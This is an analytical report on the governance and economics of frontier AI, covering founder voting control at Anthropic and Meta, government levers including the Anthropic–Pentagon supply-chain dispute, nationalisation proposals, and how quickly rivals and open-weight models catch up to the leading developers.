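Meta has no comparable foundation or trust. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61% of the votes, mostly through shares with extra voting rights. Issuing ordinary shares to pay for data centres would gradually reduce that percentage. If Meta issued new voting shares and Zuckerberg bought none, his share of the votes would fall to 50% once the new shares carried about 22% as many votes as all existing shares.

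In October 2026 Meta announced a plan to create Class C shares with no votes, give them to existing shareholders, and later sell more of them to fund its spending on AI. The plan would let Zuckerberg sell up to half his stake over time and keep control of the company. Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports ten lawsuits against the plan, with the California teachers' pension fund and a Danish pension company as lead plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that the directors gave in to undue pressure from Zuckerberg, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta says it needs more flexible ways to raise money.

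Meta has agreed not to issue the shares until the case is over, and the trial is due to start on 19 April 2027. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* adds that the delay also holds up a planned $60 billion share sale. Shareholders without enough votes to defeat Zuckerberg have still slowed him down, because courts can enforce directors' legal duties. In 2017 Meta dropped a similar plan shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify in another shareholder lawsuit.

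At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares that carry ten votes each. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic divides its founders' power among seven people.

These arrangements weaken the premise that whoever supplies the capital decides how AI is first used. At Anthropic and Meta, outside investors can provide tens of billions of dollars without gaining a majority of the votes, which leaves control with an even smaller group than the one providing the money.

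### Protecting a mission or removing a check?

Supporters of founder control argue that a company developing dangerous technology must be able to give up profit. Testing a model for another three months, or not releasing it at all, could cost billions of dollars, and shareholders who could replace the directors might not allow it. They might also accept a takeover bid from a buyer who cared less about safety. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors. The company presents this as a risk to investors, but it is the structure's main appeal to people who want the mission protected.

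Control by founders is common among technology companies and has not obviously hurt their investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that newly listed US technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years since 1980, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control caused the better returns, since founders of the most sought-after companies are in the best position to insist on keeping control. Share prices also measure investors' gains, which may have little to do with whether the public benefited.

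Meta's history is the critics' clearest evidence. For years, activist shareholders used the company's annual meetings to raise concerns about children's safety, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Nobody can know what Meta would have done if those shareholders had been able to win a vote, and many other investors might have sided with management. But the activists identified a serious problem early, and the voting structure made it easy for Meta to ignore them.

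Ordinary shareholders are an odd substitute for the public, though, because they vote in proportion to their money and most of them probably want higher returns. Giving them more power over Anthropic could make it more accountable but less cautious. A trust might be a better check if its members were independent, knew the subject and could act against the founders. Mowshowitz doubts that the members of Anthropic's trust know the subject well enough, and describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

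Control of the votes lets founders overrule shareholders who object to a delay, but customers can still move to another developer in the meantime. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that it will lose to rivals unless its AI can help build better AI.

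## How can governments gain control of advanced AI?

The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt data centre every two days, but it has put little of that money into AI. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 alone. The federal figure leaves out what agencies spend on their own staff and machines, and probably most secret work, but that spending would have to be enormous to close the gap. European governments committed even less, about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same period.

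The US government has paid for and owned very large technology projects before. In the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, it owned the factories and the bombs, though companies such as DuPont built and ran the factories under contract. In the Apollo programme, contractors built the spacecraft, and the space agency NASA owned and flew them. A 2009 Congressional Research Service comparison found that each programme cost about 0.4% of national output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, the price of three one-gigawatt data centres.

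A rich state could probably afford to build a frontier AI developer, but no Western state has done so. The most likely reason is that AI has millions of customers, so investors paid for the leading developers before any government needed to. Governments that wanted the atomic bomb had to pay for it themselves because it had no private customers. A state that wants control of advanced AI now has to gain it over developers that other people own.

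### Control through spending

Governments usually get advanced AI by buying it under ordinary procurement law, with money the legislature has approved. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A customer gets only the rights in the contract. It can demand more if the supplier needs the business, but by late October 2026 Anthropic was taking in more than the contract's full value each day.

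A state can also build its own systems. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, which puts the US Department of Energy in charge of a national effort to speed up science with AI. Stanford HAI notes that people have compared its ambition to the Manhattan Project. Its legal basis is much weaker than the Manhattan Project's, because a president can direct agencies and their laboratories by executive order but needs Congress for new money. The department decides who uses its supercomputers, but it relies on private companies for chips and the strongest models. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia.

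Publicly backed supercomputers are now common. Stanford HAI counts 85 in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, including those that governments share with companies. The counts don't account for each machine's size, and private owners still hold most large-scale AI compute.

China also puts public money into companies through government guidance funds. National and local authorities set up these funds, often bring in other investors, and buy shares in companies in industries the state wants to develop. The funds have invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms. That is about nine times the US total for contracts and grants, but unlike that spending, it is money the investors hope to get back. The funds have also spread it over many firms, so the total is a poor measure of how much China has spent on frontier models.

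The Gulf monarchies invest abroad through sovereign wealth funds, which manage a state's savings. MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, was one of the first equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Such a fund has the same legal rights as any other shareholder, and even large investors in frontier developers often get few votes. A promise to build data centres on its territory may be worth more to a Gulf state than the shares.

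A government can hold shares in a domestic company for strategic reasons, but how much control it gains depends on the terms. In 2025, the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised, but it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. That year it also took a single "golden share" in US Steel. The share carries no claim on profits but lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad, so the government has more control over US Steel than over Intel, despite owning far less of it. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) complains that Trump's supporters, who used to call Democrats socialists, now welcome government stakes in private companies.

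### Control through law

Governments can also give orders to companies they neither fund nor own. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders before private ones and demand information from industry. President Biden used the act in October 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. It is unclear whether the act could force a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards. Chinese law is broader as written, since the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

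Governments can also use export rules to control who gets the chips needed for advanced AI. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department can require a licence to send advanced chips abroad, and since October 2022 it has used this power to restrict sales to China. The rules can deny foreign developers computing power without the US government spending anything on AI itself. But smugglers get around them, and a government can relax them in exchange for something else it wants. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Export rules also don't control how American companies use their chips at home.

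### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The hardest test so far of a government's power over an AI developer came when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. By Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. That September, the Pentagon insisted on a model available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

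According to WFMD, the Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called illegal, nor autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Amodei accepted that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. The two sides therefore agreed on much of the substance, at least in public, but disagreed about whether a supplier may set limits beyond those in the law.

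The table follows Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account of the appeals court's opinion. Some of the other dates come from the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| 2026 | Event |
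|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, orders "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives him until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds Anthropic a supply chain risk; two notices under two laws follow the next day |
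| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.; it challenges the other notice in California |
| Late March | The California judge blocks the government's measures while her case proceeds |
| 8 April | The appeals court declines to suspend the designation before it |
| 27 August | The California judge sets aside one designation for good |
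| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

The government had several tools and used most of them. In a public statement on the day he refused, Amodei said the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of Claude's safeguards. He pointed out that this made little sense alongside its other threat, since the department was treating Claude as essential to national security while calling its maker a danger to it. Hegseth chose the supply chain laws, which let an agency exclude a supplier whose product might be sabotaged or tampered with. Officials had normally reserved the supply chain risk label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

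The measures reached well beyond the military's own computers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government banned all defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military". The ban could have cost Anthropic far more than the Pentagon contract. The court called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation before her violated the statute and punished Anthropic for public statements about AI policy that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

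The appeals court was reviewing a designation under a different and broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as needed. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could change Claude's weights and guardrails. It also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. This made officials wonder whether the company might cut off their access during an operation. Anthropic said the episode was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch".

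Two of the three judges sided with the Pentagon. They accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives did not matter under this law. They reasoned that Anthropic, though it had no kill switch, shapes each new version of Claude in training, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulation.

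This reasoning could apply to other AI developers. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The government's remaining argument was mainly that Anthropic trains the model and can issue updates, which is true of every developer that sells a model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

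The Pentagon had a good reason to buy from someone other than Anthropic, because an army cannot easily plan around a tool that may refuse a lawful order. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made this argument after the California ruling, writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". But the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without calling Anthropic a security risk. Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the department used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

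The dispute was still open in late November. On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

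The day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He also complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a wider set of limits than the two in Anthropic's court filings. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

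The government could therefore shut a developer out, though doing so also did the government some harm. But after nine months it still had not obtained Claude on its own terms. Anthropic could hold out partly because it had many other customers. A smaller supplier that depended on defence work would probably have given in, and the appeals court's ruling makes a supplier more likely to give in next time.

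### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump at the White House. Executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it too. The companies promise to work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.

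Signing was voluntary, and the accord appears to have no legal force. It sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, though the company would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Given what happened to Anthropic, that anger may deter companies, but it is unpredictable and need not be related to safety.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the announcement that gives the group authority over companies or a role in enforcing the accord. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the group has 120 days to report on risks and on what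 the federal government's role should be, so the report would be due in early February 2027.

The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the founding memorandum, under which prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, before bringing charges in cases involving AI. The memorandum places no duty on developers, although better coordination could help the department prosecute them more effectively.

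Governments also need to know what a model can do in order to control it, and the US government is weak at this. The federal centre that tests new models gets $10 million a year, and Anthropic spends that much on compute in a little over two hours. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This could bring the centre more money and attention, or it could let political staff soften its findings.

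### Proposals to take over the companies

Proposals for public ownership of AI companies had looked hopeless, but they became more viable when Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced a bill that would put US AI firms under 50% public ownership and pay every American a $1,000 dividend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. A few days before the vote, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs".

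Owning half the shares would not automatically give a government control. At Anthropic, because of the founders' special share, a government with half the ordinary shares would have only about a quarter of all votes, and the founders could still outvote it. A law meant to give the public control would also have to change the voting rules.

Full nationalisation would also face constitutional limits. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic alone at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Researchers could still resign after the government took over their company.

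Congress seems unlikely to try to take control of advanced AI soon. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), from early December, lists the leading ideas as federal safety standards, independent testing, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. It does not list public ownership, and it reports no consensus even on the ideas it does list.

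A separate pair of bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, comes closest to confiscation. The bills would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. A company that broke the pause or the ban would lose its federal charter and could forfeit its intellectual property and assets. Heffernan notes in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile commentary on the Democrats' plans, that neither version had received a hearing or a vote. Both bills expire with the old Congress in January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced. Trump could veto new versions, and Democrats will have far fewer than the 67 Senate votes needed to override him.

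### Should there be one national project?

Some people want the government to go further and merge the leading developers into a single project, or make one of them its sole contractor. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as capable as people at every mental task.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known argument for a single government-led project. He argues that a start-up cannot protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, so one theft could erase any American lead. Companies racing each other also can't easily slow down when a model looks dangerous, whereas a single project well ahead of China could give up part of its lead to work on safety. Pooling resources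 might increase that lead. At the end of 2025, the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates together had three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, tentatively concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would be worse than several. AGI here means roughly human-level AI. Merging developers would end the race among Western companies, but it could alarm China into racing harder, and it is unclear whether a merged project would move faster or slower without competitors. Forethought also found the effect on security unclear. A single project would have fewer places to protect, but it would be a more tempting target, and the government could help several companies protect themselves.

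Forethought's deciding argument against a single AI project was that it would concentrate power. When there are several developers, each can expose or outcompete another that abuses its position, and customers and officials can switch to a rival. A single project would remove those checks and give a few officials access to the strongest systems, which they might use to seize more power.

Critics of this conclusion doubt that private rivals are much of a check. Aschenbrenner finds it reckless to leave technology of such military importance to company executives, when a government at least has courts, elections and a chain of command. This is a serious objection, because the founders who control Anthropic and Meta answer to very few people. But government checks work slowly and often depend on information that a secret project would withhold. For example, Congress as a whole knew almost nothing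 about the Manhattan Project while funding it.

The Manhattan Project is also weak support for the argument about security, because Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb despite military guards, isolated sites and strict secrecy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rival states to notice a government crash programme and try to sabotage it, because a rival that believes it is about to lose permanently has little reason to wait.

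Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon over Claude gives some support to Forethought's worry. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and take it to court because it was a separate company with its own customers. Researchers inside a national project who objected to the same uses could complain or resign, but the government would keep the model. People who think elected governments should have the final say over military technology may see that control as an argument for a national project.

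### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments will never face this choice because no frontier developer is based in their country. Many now aim for what Stanford HAI calls AI sovereignty, the ability to make their own decisions about the AI used within their borders. Public supercomputers are a popular first step, but they are unevenly spread. South Asia has two, the Middle East and North Africa three, and Latin America and the Caribbean eight.

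Foreign companies are building much of this "sovereign" infrastructure. OpenAI has extended its Stargate programme through partnerships with countries including the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, India and Norway. Nvidia sells "AI factories", usually built with a local telecommunications company. A domestic data centre gives a government legal power over the building and some protection if a foreign cloud provider withdraws. But the government still depends on a foreign company for the chips, often on another for the model, and on the American government for permission to export the chips. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and electricity, but it needed American export licences for its most advanced chips.

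A large market can make up for some of this. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to disclose information about them, and to assess and reduce the risks of especially powerful ones. The rules apply to American companies that sell there, and most will comply rather than lose so many customers. If a small country passed the same law, companies might stop selling their newest models there.

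Running an open-weight model on domestic machines gives such a country more independence, though it may have to settle for a weaker model. If a ministry rents a frontier model instead, the developer's terms can change because of a dispute in Washington that doesn't involve the ministry. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to other American developers, and one of two courts sided with it. A ministry in another country that objected to its supplier's terms would have much less leverage.

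## How long does the first owner's lead last?

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. If the same happens to advanced AI, a capability that first costs companies billions will soon be available to other organisations for very little, and being first will not bring a lasting advantage. But falling costs also help those companies, which can spend the savings on developing better AI.

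### Two effects of cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. Training gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar and better methods need fewer calculations. More organisations can then afford to reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and every organisation gets more performance for the money it already spends (the "performance effect").

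One illustration has three kinds of developer, each with a fixed budget. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost of reaching any level of capability falls by three quarters each year.

| Developer | Training budget | Reaches the capability after | What the budget is worth in five years, at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $1 billion | No wait | $1 trillion |
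| Smaller company | $50 million | 2.2 years | $51 billion |
| University group | $1 million | 5 years | $1 billion |

After five years all three have the capability. The large company has by then moved on to systems that would have cost $1 trillion at the start, and it still has a thousand times the university group's budget. It can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, even though the others eventually match each capability it develops. In reality, leaders have also raised their budgets faster than other developers, which widens the gap.

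The performance effect stops mattering when there is nothing left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement is now worth almost nothing. Smaller developers catch up once performance reaches this kind of ceiling, although a leader may keep its customers if it has built its model into software they already use. Direct competition may have no such ceiling. For example, a trading firm whose model is slightly faster than its rivals' can take most of the profit, however good all the models are.

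### How fast does the cost fall?

The cost of a fixed capability after a number of years is its original cost divided by the yearly rate of improvement, once for each year. For a capability first reached for $1 billion, three years of improvement give:

*$1 billion ÷ 3³ = $37 million, if the cost falls threefold a year*

*$1 billion ÷ 6³ = $5 million, if it falls sixfold a year*

A research institute might raise $5 million from a foundation, but $37 million would probably have to come from a company or a government. Who can follow therefore depends heavily on the rate, which nobody knows precisely.

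*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that each year chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better methods make that computing 2.8 times as effective. Together these cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 3.9 a year. The 2.8 figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, with the same improvement in chips, the cost falls by a factor of 2.5 to 7.4 a year. The $1 billion capability would then cost between $2.5 million and $61 million after three years.

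Individual cases fall inside this range. The ImageNet figures imply about a 3.8-fold fall each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. The price of using a model has fallen faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold each year, the slowest of the estimates they had. Prices are a less reliable guide, though, because a company can cut them at its own expense to win customers.

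Small developers may not get the full benefit of better methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found much of the improvement in methods helps larger training runs more, so a university group may gain less from a new technique than OpenAI does. Leading developers also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies.

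### Four months behind

Anyone with enough chips can run open-weight models, so how far they trail closed models is a more direct measure of the lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025.

Epoch AI measures the lag between closed and open-weight models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, much as exam boards compare candidates who sat different papers. The lag is roughly the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's score. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

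A four-month lead is surprisingly short. If costs fall by a factor of 3.9 each year, four months of progress makes a model only about a third cheaper to train. Yet Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, spent less than a twentieth as much on research compute in a year as OpenAI did. General progress in chips and methods cannot explain that gap, so either followers must be saving money in other ways or the index must be overstating how close they are.

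Followers can save money through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. If distillation is much of the reason the lag is short, leaders have some control over its length. They could block accounts that collect answers in bulk, sell their best models to fewer customers, or hide the intermediate reasoning that makes answers most useful for training. The lag might then grow even if followers' own research got no worse.

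The index may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Developers know which public tests people use to compare models and can prepare for them, so a model may do worse on an unfamiliar job than its score suggests. The comparison also leaves out models that developers have finished but not released, so it starts measuring the lag too late. The developers of open-weight models are often large themselves, as Alibaba and Meta are. Their models show how soon outsiders can run a capability, which is sooner than a small organisation could create it.

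Even a four-month lead can be worth a great deal. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in about $23 billion every four months. Some of its customers would stay even if a free model were equally good, but others are presumably paying so they don't have to wait for one.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between two towns costs as much as the first and often carries passengers the first could have carried. In AI, a second developer duplicates the cost of training. If training costs *F* and each of *Q* answers costs *c*, one developer can serve everyone for *F + cQ*. Two developers that train equally good models and split the customers spend a total of *2F + cQ*.

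Korinek and Vipra took this argument furthest in their first draft of September 2023, where they expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. GPT-4 had no equal at the time. OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold OpenAI's models, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI that year. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons, people preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. The revised paper describes fierce competition and treats concentration as a future risk.

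Their argument is still persuasive if training costs grow faster than the market, because the market could then support fewer and fewer developers. But Anthropic's accounts show its compute bill growing about fivefold between an average quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while its revenue grew about fifteenfold. Although this is one company in an exceptional year, a market growing that fast can support several firms with high fixed costs.

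The evidence from prices is mixed. Korinek and Vipra compared the market in 2024 to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes a price war in 2026, with discounts of up to 75%, and claims that developers lose money on virtually all their users. But Anthropic's paying customers paid more than six times what it cost to serve them, at least if its accounts divide costs sensibly. Either customers must see real differences between models, or the shortage of chips must have stopped rivals from undercutting one another. Anthropic looks like one of a few firms with distinct products, each using today's sales to pay for the next model.

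Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the comparison with railways fails because the second developer does not have to pay *F*. Training the best model is very expensive, but they say that matching it six months later is cheap. A leader that raised its prices too far would lose customers to the follower. They also reject a comparison with social media, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. Some scholars had expected a similar effect in AI because more users would supply more training data. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good environments, and a newcomer can hire them.

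They support the claim that following the leader is cheap partly with a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a leading model for $294,000. This figure covers only the last stage of training. By DeepSeek's own account, the underlying model cost more than $5 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Even so, the total is much less than the billions OpenAI spends.

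Their key assumption is that customers will accept a model that is six months old. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag suggests that free models are about six months behind, if not less. But Anthropic can still charge several times its running costs, so many businesses evidently don't see the free models as close substitutes. Some of those businesses may change their minds when older models are good enough for their work. A law firm that needs contracts summarised can eventually stop upgrading, while a software company competing on speed may never be able to.

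Goldstein and Salib's argument also covers only the market for models, not chips or cloud computing. They are responding to Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), whose *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* finds concentration within and across several layers of the industry. Both could be right, since ten developers could compete fiercely on price while all renting from the same three or four cloud companies. Much of the profit and bargaining power would then go to the cloud companies.

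### Can small developers catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues make a stronger claim than Goldstein and Salib. They argue that even a developer whose budget never grows will end up with nearly the same capabilities as the richest one, because each extra dollar spent on training adds less capability than the last.

They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can always guess what a person will write next. The rest shrinks with compute, but slowly. In their main example two developers start with $1,000. One spends $1,000 on every model it trains, and the other spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from better chips and methods. With these numbers, the avoidable loss falls by about 19% a year for the small developer and 34% for the rich one. The gap between them, as a share of the loss they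 started with, is:

*gap after t years = 0.809ᵗ − 0.664ᵗ*

The lead peaks at about 24% after a little over three years, then shrinks to 10% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty. By the tenth year, the rich developer is spending $336 million on a model for rather little benefit. By the twentieth, it would be spending more than $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. It would have stopped spending at this rate before then, so the lead would be even smaller.

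Gundlach and colleagues checked this against test scores and got mixed results. Models that were cheap to use had nearly caught up with the best ones, but the gap looked constant or growing for small models, which they used as a rough stand-in for cheap training. So they have better evidence for cheap use than for cheap development.

The prediction that small developers will catch up mainly assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. That text contains a limited amount to learn, so everyone eventually learns most of it. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure what happens when models learn from tasks or from data that other models produce. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now central to progress, as Goldstein and Salib themselves argue. The shift to reinforcement learning weakens the case for one kind of monopoly, but it also makes it less certain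 that small developers will catch up.

A year later, the same group and two more researchers narrowed the claim (Fogelson et al.). They proved that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On a measure without a maximum, the gap closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute. The gap between two models can therefore close on one measure and widen on another.

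Their example is the length of task a model can complete. When a model must get every step of a long task right, a small difference in errors per step makes a large difference to the length of task it can complete. In the table, both models' error rates fall tenfold between "now" and "later".

| Model | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
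| Cheaper model, now | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Frontier model, now | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Cheaper model, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Frontier model, later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

The frontier model's lead on the short task falls from nearly 9 percentage points to less than 1, but its lead in task length grows from about 600 steps to more than 6,000. Customers who check the work every ten steps will soon be happy with the cheaper model, while those who want to hand over a whole project will keep paying for the frontier one.

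Fogelson and colleagues found the same pattern when they projected data from METR, an organisation that measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled people. In the projection, the gap in task length kept growing, while the gap in success on tasks of fixed length eventually closed. They call the projection stylised, and it assumes that shared progress continues. The open-weight lag is consistent with this pattern, because Epoch AI's index has no maximum score and the gap on it had not closed by mid-2026. A few months of data are not enough to confirm the pattern, and open-weight developers have been increasing their budgets too.

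*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its model of training, a small model in some cases never matches a large one, however much data it learns from. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to run AI on a laptop than for a developer on a fixed budget, who can train larger models as computing gets cheaper.

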